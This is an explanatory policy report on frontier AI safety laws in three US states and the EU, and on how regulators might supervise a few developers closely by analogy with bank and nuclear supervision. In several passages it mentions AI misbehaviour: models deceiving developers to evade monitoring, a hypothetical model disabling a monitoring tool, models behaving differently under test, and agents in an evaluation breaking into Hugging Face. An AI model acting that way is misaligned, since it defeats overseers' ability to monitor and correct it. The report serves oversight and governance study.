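# Supervising a small number of frontier AI developers: what a regulator gains and whether it lasts

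## Which firms do frontier AI laws cover?

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The governors of California, New York and Illinois signed such laws between September 2025 and July 2026, and the European Union's AI Act contains comparable rules for what it calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. Unlike most safety regulation, these laws cover very few companies. An agency that regulates chemical plants oversees thousands of sites and does not inspect most of them in a given year, while the officials in charge of a frontier AI law could call every large developer in an afternoon. Whether the small number gives a regulator an advantage, and whether that advantage lasts, depends on which firms the laws cover and on the tests that determine coverage.

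### Frontier models, compute thresholds and the revenue test

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines its terms in layers, and the other two states largely copied its definitions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis from the month the bill became law, describes a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, produces general rather than specialised output, and can take on many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

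A compute threshold is a legal trigger stated as the number of operations used in training. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers over and over until its outputs improve, and each adjustment takes multiplications and additions that a developer can count. Suppose a company has 10,000 specialised chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so they would need about 29 days to reach a threshold of 10^25 operations and about 290 days to reach one of 10^26. To reach the higher threshold in a month, the company would need 100,000 chips. Few organisations can pay for that many, so a compute threshold covers only a short list of firms.

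The threshold of 10^26 operations is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, whereas nobody can be sure of a model's dangerous abilities until the model exists. But the threshold is only loosely connected to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research finding marks out models above it as especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, chose the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. It is also unclear whether repeated work should count twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether the total should include the computing power used to produce artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer to trigger the law by a property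 of the company, such as its yearly spending on research.

SB 53 already bases its coverage partly on the company. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and it counts the computing power the person intends to use as well as the power already used. A firm can therefore be covered before it finishes training any model above the computing threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

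The compute test applies to a model, and the revenue test applies to a company. A start-up that uses investors' money to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but has little revenue, is a frontier developer exempt from the heavier duties. A retailer with $50 billion in sales that only builds a shopping assistant on another company's model is not covered by the law. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a parent company with high revenue cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

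The list of covered firms is deliberately short. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that late amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill.

### What a safety framework contains

The main duty on large developers in all three states is to write, publish and follow a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statutes) that explains how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. SB 53 requires the framework to cover, among other things, the capability levels at which the developer would consider a model potentially catastrophic, the precautions it takes at those levels, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), its response to incidents, and the risks of using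 its own models internally.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in share prices and harm from information that anyone could have found elsewhere.

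SB 53 sets no standard that a developer's framework has to meet. Each developer chooses its own danger levels and precautions, and the law then holds it to what it wrote. An official checking whether ten firms comply must therefore read ten different frameworks.

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the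 deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Large developers must also publish a framework, review it yearly, justify any material change within 30 days, and summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments in each transparency report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, they must send the Office a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

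Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls these recurring filings "a continuous feedback loop" between firms and the state. That seems generous, because the developer writes the summaries and the committee's long list of the bill's provisions includes no power for the Office to demand the assessments behind them. California officials read what the public reads, apart from incident reports, internal-use summaries and whatever whistleblowers bring to the attorney general. Supervision as practiced in banking requires more than this, since officials there can demand non-public information and have discretion over how to act on it.

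Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought most of its text into line with California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies the same compute and revenue tests as California's law to developers who make their models available in New York, and it excludes companies that only use, host, license or build on other people's models (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports are nearly identical to California's, but incident reports are due within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

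The larger difference is who receives the reports. New York is creating an oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office can write rules, a general power that California gave no agency in comparable form. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that these rules may add reporting or publication requirements, for instance on what a firm must disclose after an incident. A large developer must file a statement identifying the business and its main owners before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must renew the statement every two years. It must also pay a proportionate share of the office's running costs, and each share could be substantial because so few firms pay.

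Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out this requirement in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, and neither of the other two states imposes it. California's legislators had considered audits starting in 2030 but dropped them. The Illinois law otherwise follows the pattern of the other two. The required contents of a transparency report, as described in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, match California's almost item for item. According to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure filing and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later. DWT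 also regards the three laws together as a de facto national standard, since a developer of frontier models is unlikely to stay out of all three states.

Congress could displace these state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The draft keeps the 10^26 threshold and a similar definition of a large developer, but a company would need more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer. It would also require large developers to hire a federally licensed auditor, known as an independent verification organisation, within a year of enactment and every six months after that. If Congress passed the draft in this form, nearly the same large firms would be covered, though the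 regulator would change a great deal.

### The European Union's rules

The AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, a much wider class than frontier developers, a category the Act does not have. It adds duties for providers whose models carry systemic risk. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, uses a low threshold for general-purpose models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* puts it at 10^23 training operations for models that can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once cumulative training passes 10^25 operations.

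The American statutes make the compute threshold part of the definition, whereas European law treats it as evidence of capability that a provider can rebut. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the provider to argue in the same notification that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that the provider never reported, or one below the threshold. The European Commission lists the evidence it may use to do so, including evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools. A provider that objects to a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

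All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, test them by simulated attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the models against theft (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025). The risks covered are broader than California's, and include harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyber offence and loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The rules first applied in August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Many providers meet their duties by signing a code of practice, which includes a chapter requiring them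 to write a safety framework much like the American kind.

Europe's list is longer than the American ones for three reasons. First, its compute threshold is ten times lower. The cluster in the example above would need most of a year to make its owner a frontier developer in California, but only a month to produce a model that Europe presumes to have systemic risk. Second, Europe has no revenue test, so a young company with little income carries all the systemic-risk duties that California reserves for large developers. Third, Europe can designate models that no compute threshold would catch. Location does little to shorten the list, since the rules apply to any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever it has its headquarters.

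### How many firms are on the lists

The United States does not yet have an official register of covered firms. Under SB 53, each company determines for itself whether it is covered. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) advises businesses to do this analysis and keep repeating it, because the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes. New York should produce the first official American count, because its Department of Financial Services will have to publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. The list will omit any firm that wrongly thinks it is exempt, at least until someone notices the error.

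For now, only a handful of outside estimates exist, and they measure slightly different things. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers approximately five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but it gives no method. It also asserts that no existing model meets the 10^26 threshold. That fits poorly with its count, because the law could then cover those companies only through training runs they had begun but not finished.

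The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counts three models above California's thresholds, from developers "like OpenAI and xAI", so at most three firms are behind them. This figure deserves some caution because the Centre also describes the law as including fines of up to $10 million and a power for the attorney general to redefine who is covered, both of which the legislature had removed before the bill became law. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the widest range, five to ten American firms, but they were describing the companies able to build frontier systems in mid-2025 rather than applying any statute.

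Much of the disagreement comes from missing information. Developers do not always disclose how much computing power they used, and Ball and Ramakrishnan could not say whether OpenAI's o1 and o3 models had crossed 10^26 operations. Counting only models known to exceed that threshold gives a lower figure than counting companies with the money and chips to exceed it. The higher figures are probably more accurate, because SB 53 includes firms that have only started a large enough training run. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* mentions ChatGPT and Claude to illustrate the kind of developer SB 315 is aimed at, but does not include a count.

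On 24 August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that more than 30 companies around the world received one. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, explains that the letters went to providers of general-purpose models, and that those with systemic-risk models received extra questions. The total is therefore not a count of firms with systemic-risk models. It is not clear how many firms got the extra questions, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not specify which companies were involved.

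In July 2025 The Star gave Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as examples of companies under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The American estimates do not include Mistral, a French developer. An official list of the general-purpose models with systemic risk would settle the matter. The Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, requires the Commission to publish such a list and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list will be of models rather than companies, and one company may have several on it.

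A reasonable working estimate is that the American and European rules together cover about five to fifteen firms. The lower end has some support from people who have looked at the industry. The upper end is an inference from Europe's lower threshold and could change if a list of covered firms is published.

### How other regulated industries compare

The laws most similar to the frontier AI laws are rules for hazardous chemicals. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program, a facility that holds more than a set quantity of a listed dangerous substance must write a plan for preventing and responding to accidents. The European Union's Seveso Directive works in much the same way. Like SB 53, both regimes set a measurable threshold and require the operator to write a safety document. Each covers roughly 12,000 sites, about a thousand for every frontier developer. One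 company may own dozens of sites, but inspectors work site by site.

Nuclear power is an intermediate case. The United States has had 54 operating nuclear plants in recent years, few enough for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to station inspectors at them. In banking, the group under the closest supervision is about as small as the group of frontier AI developers. Out of several thousand American banks, the Federal Reserve has reserved its fullest supervision for eight domestic holding companies, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs.

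The eight banks are therefore the closest match to frontier AI developers in number, but the law gives their supervisor different powers. Federal Reserve examiners can enter a bank and inspect its books. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries, and New York's new office has yet to write its rules. Of the three AI regulators, the AI Office in Brussels has so far done the most supervision, through formal requests for information. Having few firms to oversee makes close supervision possible, but a regulator still needs the legal powers and staff to do it.

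Such a short list may help a regulator in four ways, though each claim needs testing. First, a regulator with ten firms can fit its demands to each firm's models, security and organisation. Second, it can assign named staff to a single firm for long enough to know it well. Third, it can put the same questions to all the firms at once, compare their practices directly and see which of them has fallen behind. Fourth, enforcement should cost less, because there are few firms to watch and few cases to bring.

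## How does a regulator supervise one firm closely?

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an article by Peter Wills for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, defines supervision as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion to act on it. A regulator needs both to fit its demands to one firm. Wills's model is banking, where supervisors read internal documents, interview employees at every level, examine new products before launch and require changes when something worries them.

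### Information and discretion

Besides receiving reports, a supervisor can ask for a document or sit in on a meeting without first opening an investigation. It also has discretion over how to respond, and might give informal advice, require a change in practice, delay a launch or impose a formal penalty.

Each power is of little use alone. Suppose a developer tells California's Office of Emergency Services, in a quarterly summary, that an unreleased model twice disabled a monitoring tool during internal use. An official who can only receive summaries cannot tell whether this was an ordinary software fault or an attempt to escape monitoring. Access to the logs might show which it was, but an official with no power to respond could only hope that the developer fixed the problem. An official who could delay the model's release without seeing the logs would be guessing. Michael Bennett argues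 in an essay on the forum LessWrong that the power to ask for more than a standard report already involves discretion, because someone has to choose what to ask for.

Discretion also helps officials get information. Wills argues that firms have a reason to be open if openness earns them lighter oversight, and officials can offer that only if they are allowed to treat firms differently.

For frontier AI, Wills would start with a statutory ban on, for example, training a model above a compute threshold without submitting to supervision. Officials would at first collect regular reports and spread good safety practices among developers. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Wills favours this sequence because the worst risks are still speculative, and officials could build expertise before anyone wrote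 detailed rules that the technology would soon make obsolete.

Wills lists several drawbacks of this approach. Officials with wide discretion may decide arbitrarily or block useful products, and firms may not know what compliance requires. Officials may also become too deferential to companies that pay far better than the government. And whoever holds a developer's secrets becomes a target for hackers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has seen confidential material from several developers, reported two security incidents from the first half of 2026 (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and in May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. The May attempt failed, and METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. A public supervisor with records from every developer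 would be a more attractive target.

Because of these drawbacks, Wills argues in the full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, that supervision is justified only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the dangers of official discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is the hardest to establish at present because the state laws are too new to show how much published frameworks and fines can do without supervision.

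### What staff assigned to one firm add

Bennett's essay argues for dedicated continuous supervision, in which the regulator receives information throughout the year and particular officials follow a single company for long enough to know it. This is more demanding than giving a regulator all of Wills's powers, because a regulator with those powers could still send whichever official was free that week.

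Officials who supervise one firm closely learn how its systems work, how its managers think about risk, and which employees can answer a particular question. They also hear things informally, because people on both sides expect to deal with each other again. They can ask new questions, which are harder for a firm to prepare for than the fixed questions in a standard report. Continuous attention matters most where conditions can deteriorate between inspections. A bank can fail within days, and an AI developer may start using a powerful model internally months before its public release would prompt outside testing.

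Bennett accepts that close supervision is expensive, and thinks it affordable only where accidents would do great damage and the regulator has few firms to oversee. He finds the full version only in nuclear power and finance. By his count, three to six American companies work at the frontier of AI, which would make close supervision practical for now. If the number grew, he would keep it for a top tier and supervise the rest more lightly. Nuclear power and finance show that governments can sustain such a system, but not that it is worth the expense. Bennett warns that public fear of nuclear accidents may explain the close supervision of power plants as well as any calculation of costs and benefits does.

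Turnover also limits how well officials get to know a firm. At the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises most of the largest financial firms in the United States, the senior officer in charge of a firm may stay for up to five years. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) reports that the average stay at the largest firms from 2000 onwards was about 2.3 years. That is long enough to learn a bank's habits, but an official supervising an AI developer might have to relearn much of the technology two or three times in the same period.

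### A supervisory year at a large American bank

Eisenbach and colleagues, who were economists and officials at the New York Fed, describe how its teams worked between about 2014 and 2016. Suppose, for example, that a bank has begun lending heavily to developers of office buildings.

The team starts by listing the main risks the bank faces, including office lending, given its businesses, strategy and finances. The senior officer then writes a supervision plan for the coming year, leaving some time free for surprises. The bank does not see this plan. A committee of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve sets the final priorities and reviews them twice a year.

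The team receives daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports from the bank, and it can request any other report or data the bank produces. It pays particular attention to what the bank wrote for its own managers and directors, because those papers show what the decision makers knew. Nobody could read everything closely, so the team mostly looks for changes. In the invented case, it notices that the bank's office loans have doubled in six months.

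Each member of the team has counterparts at the bank. The senior officer meets the chief executive and the board, financial analysts meet the chief financial officer, and other specialists meet the heads of business lines or the internal auditors. Some meetings have no fixed agenda, and an official may ask, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" The team often asks several people the same question, which can reveal problems, such as when the head of lending thinks the bank has a limit on office loans and the risk manager has never heard of one.

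The team can now look at office lending in depth through a targeted examination. It gives the bank written notice, requests information, and sets out the questions and procedures in a memo. Examiners may test individual loans against the bank's own policies. They write up their findings, present them to the bank in a closing meeting and send a formal report. Teams often prefer a less formal investigation, known as enhanced continuous monitoring, because it can start sooner. In 2014 staff covering the largest firms spent about 60 percent of their time on routine monitoring and other everyday work, about 13 percent on examinations of single firms and about 11 percent on the less formal investigations.

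Once a year the team uses its evidence to propose a rating from 1 (best) to 5, with separate ratings for areas such as risk management and capital. The committee usually reviews the ratings of all the largest firms together to keep them consistent. A poor rating can prevent a bank from merging or opening branches. The Federal Reserve adopted a different scale for its largest firms in 2018, but poor ratings can still have similar consequences.

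In the invented case, the team would probably send the bank a "matter requiring attention", a confidential notice that describes the weakness and sets a deadline for correcting it. More urgent notices demand immediate action. The more severe actions are confidential agreements that may restrict the bank's business, and then public orders and fines. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed issued about 1,500 notices to the largest firms but took only about 40 of the more severe actions. The team keeps checking until it believes the correction will last. The ordinary notices that the New York Fed had closed by November 2014 had taken an average of 1.4 years to close.

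These figures show that supervisors using their discretion nearly always begin, and usually end, with a private instruction. The figures do not measure whether this made banks safer, a question that Eisenbach and colleagues deliberately leave aside.

### Resident inspectors and joint supervisory teams

Nuclear regulators go furthest in using dedicated staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its resident inspectors offices at the power plants they oversee. Its rules entitle them to the same immediate access as regular plant employees and forbid the operator to warn its workers that an inspector is on site. A resident inspector can walk into the control room during a shift change or watch a crew repair a pump. Specialists from the commission's regional offices visit for inspections that need their expertise.

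The European Central Bank does more of its work from a distance. For each large bank it oversees directly, it forms a joint supervisory team of its own staff and officials from the countries where the bank operates. The team's coordinator works for the central bank and usually comes from outside the bank's home country. Separate teams carry out the longer on-site inspections, so that the people who deal with the bank every week are not the only ones who judge it. After a yearly review, the central bank sets an additional capital requirement specific to each bank.

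An AI developer is more like a bank than a power plant in this respect, since most of the evidence is digital. Even the New York Fed's teams, which once spent about 90 percent of their hours at the firms, had reduced this to 55 percent by 2014. They were moving back to their own offices, partly because remote access to the firms' systems had improved and partly to protect the analysts' independence. The main exception in AI would be work on the model weights. Bennett suggests that supervisors do this at the developer's offices, because a second copy of the weights could also be stolen.

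The European staffing method might also be useful in the United States. A joint team from California, New York and Illinois could save each developer from answering three sets of similar questions and each state from having to find its own experts.

### The same year at an AI developer

No regulator yet runs such a cycle at an AI developer, but most of the steps have a plausible counterpart.

The plan would begin with the developer's risk-management process. The Federal Reserve leaves a bank responsible for identifying and managing its own risks, and checks that its methods are sound. Safety frameworks divide the work in much the same way. An official would ask who decides that a model has reached a dangerous capability level, whether that person can stop a release, and what happens if the head of a product team disagrees. This approach supervises the company rather than the model, as Ball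 and Ramakrishnan would prefer.

A regulator of AI developers would use evaluation records as a bank supervisor uses a bank's routine reports. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help a novice make a pathogen. A published report may give only the score, but the underlying record could also contain the version tested, the number of attempts, the tools the model could use, and any runs that staff discarded. These details matter because a model that fails a task when given one attempt may succeed when given a hundred. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, so officials would want to compare test results with records of ordinary use.

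The internal use of unreleased models deserves the most continuous attention. Developers use their newest models for programming and research before anyone outside the company can examine them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise at this stage, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. As an example, it cites an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Apollo Research believes that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

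In meetings, a supervisor might ask what an unreleased model can change without human approval, how much of its activity the developer monitors, and what staff did the last time an alarm went off. As at the bank, the supervisor would be wise to ask several people. A targeted examination could then sample 100 alarms and trace what happened after each one, or repeat an evaluation whose result seemed surprisingly reassuring.

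Developers have shown that they can provide some of the necessary access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, including the raw reasoning the models write out before they answer or act.

A supervisor would also have reason to examine a developer that changed its safety framework. California makes large developers publish a justification for such changes, but a supervisor could also ask for the drafts and find out whether the company's safety staff objected. If the developer raised a danger threshold a month after one of its models had come close to it, the supervisor would want to see that model's test results before accepting the published explanation.

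The bank rating would be harder to reproduce for AI developers, because supervisors can measure a bank's capital and ready cash, but researchers have no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. A supervisor could still rate a developer's processes, including how faithfully it follows its own framework. Following up on weaknesses would be easier to adapt, but it would have to happen much faster. A developer that took 1.4 years to correct a weakness in its monitoring might have replaced the model several times by then.

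### A requirement that fits one developer

Close knowledge of a firm is worth acquiring only if it leads the regulator to make better demands. Research automation is a good example. Anthropic's framework includes an early-warning threshold for when AI speeds up the company's own research to a worrying degree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed this threshold.

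METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's part in the research accounted for most of the increase. Because Anthropic relies heavily on its own models, a supervisor with these findings might require it to measure the acceleration every month and to give notice before it lets a new model take on a larger share of research.

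Another developer might have just trained its first model above the compute threshold, while its engineers still write their code with another company's assistant. A monthly measurement would mostly track the other company's product. It would also occupy staff who might be more useful protecting the new model's weights from theft. A single rule for both companies would either burden the newcomer for little benefit or be too weak for Anthropic. A regulator supervising thousands of firms would have to accept that compromise, but one supervising ten can write a separate letter to each company.

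Anthropic could fairly object if a regulator sent it a letter setting tailored requirements but sent none to a rival whose research was equally automated. Such requirements are therefore defensible only if officials also compare the firms and can explain why they treated them differently.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest existing practice is a private arrangement between a developer and outside evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and cited bank supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. The stated aim is for evaluators to understand a developer's systems as well as the developer does. Anthropic also says that evaluators should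 not own shares in the company they assess.

Six METR employees have internal access at Anthropic, and the company cannot veto their reports, Alexandre Boero reported for the French technology site Clubic in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). They have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic may require them to remove certain sensitive information, but METR may disclose the removal and whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions.

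These terms are better for METR than earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review altogether, though the company removed nothing. Even with this limited access, the reviewers saw examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

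METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report under the new terms, shows how much the right to redact still matters. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a serious reason because a report meant to reduce risk should not speed up the race between developers. But the redactions mean that readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

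OpenAI adopted a narrower arrangement with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026. Each assessor has an agreed scope, and the rules cover on-site work, conversations with employees, disputes and conflicts of interest. The assessors publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

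The assignments are short and specific. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the models' relevant reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

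Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and has already used it. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might prevent Apollo's team from reaching a definite finding. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but concludes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

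### What the evaluators cannot do

A bank that narrowed an examination in this way would be defying its supervisor, but Apollo Research can only publicise the restriction or leave. Similarly, METR can report that Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold, but it cannot order the company to measure research acceleration every month, delay a model or pay a fine. METR's influence depends on publication, so redactions weaken it more than they would weaken a public supervisor, which can act on unpublished evidence.

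In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic announced its detailed terms, and the promise not to veto reports answers part of the criticism, but not the point about authority. These arrangements are voluntary, so a developer can refuse to admit anyone.

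The evaluators also do not answer to an elected body. In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full version or the missing information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Bank supervisors also keep most of their findings confidential, but auditors who work for Congress can examine how the supervisors reached those findings.

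## How many supervisors does each firm need?

METR and Apollo Research have each put about six people on a single company. A regulator would have to cover more subjects than either, so it would need a larger team at every developer. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned about 15 to 20 people to each of eight very large financial firms. At that level, a regulator would need 150 to 200 supervisors for ten frontier developers, plus staff to write rules and bring cases.

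### Ratios in banking, nuclear power and chemicals

The Federal Reserve's figure is twelve years old, so the size of its teams may have changed. The figure also understates how much supervision a big bank receives, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, keeps its own examiners at many of the same companies.

Other regulators use fewer people. The European Central Bank took over direct supervision of about 120 banking groups in November 2014 and planned for about 1,000 supervisory posts, or roughly eight per group. That average includes managers and central specialists but excludes the national officials on the joint supervisory teams. In the early 2020s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant.

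| Regulator and date | Staff per firm or site | Staff for ten AI developers at the same ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, largest firms, 2014 | 15 to 20 | 150 to 200 |
| European Central Bank, November 2014 | about 8 | about 80 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, early 2020s | at least 2 | at least 20 |

No government could staff chemical safety this way. Two inspectors at each of the roughly 12,000 sites in the American programme would mean 24,000 inspectors, and teams the size of the Federal Reserve's would mean at least 180,000. Counting sites per inspector makes more sense. An agency with 120 inspectors, each completing 20 inspections a year, would need five years to visit every site once.

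The nuclear ratio is probably too low for AI. A reactor's design changes little from year to year, and inspectors work from detailed rules about what to check. AI developers release new models every few months and write their own safety frameworks. But the bank ratio may be too high. JPMorgan Chase has around 300,000 employees in dozens of countries, while a leading AI developer has several thousand employees and a few models that matter most for safety.

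Suppose a regulator assigned ten people to each developer. Three could follow evaluations, three the internal use of unreleased models, two the security of model weights, and one the safety framework, while one led the team. Supervising ten developers would need 100 people. Each team would still have little slack, since one resignation could halve its security staff.

### The European AI Office

Published staff figures for the AI Office vary widely because they count different groups of people. In May 2024, the European Commission planned for more than 140 staff (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*). In September 2025, the office had more than 125 and hoped to recruit another 35 by the end of the year (Transformer, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*). Two months later, it planned to hire 53 more, partly to centralise enforcement of the AI Act (Bertuzzi,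 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). Shortly before enforcement began in August 2026, Commissioner Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff.

Most of these people do not supervise developers. Some fund research, promote European AI companies or deal with other governments. Two units do most of the supervisory work. The regulation and compliance unit contributes to investigations and penalties, and the AI safety unit identifies systemic risks and possible ways to reduce them.

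The often-repeated figure of 36 people comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), which used it in late July 2026 for the unit that evaluates advanced models. This appears to be the safety unit. Virkkunen replied that the unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). The difference may come from vacancies or from how each source counted contract staff. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) reported a total of 71 people in the two units around the start of August, which is the fairest figure for the office's supervisory staff.

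The AI Office is hiring, but slowly. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that it was expanding by 38 people. Politis describes what is probably the same recruitment, with about 40 posts expected to become available across the two units during 2027. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people. The safety unit has hardly grown so far. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a late-September New York Times report that still put it at about 40 people.

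More than 30 companies received the office's first information requests in August. With exactly 30, the unit of 36 would have 1.2 people per company, and the two units together would have 2.4. Giving all 30 supervisory teams as large as those the Federal Reserve assigns to its largest banks would take 450 to 600 people.

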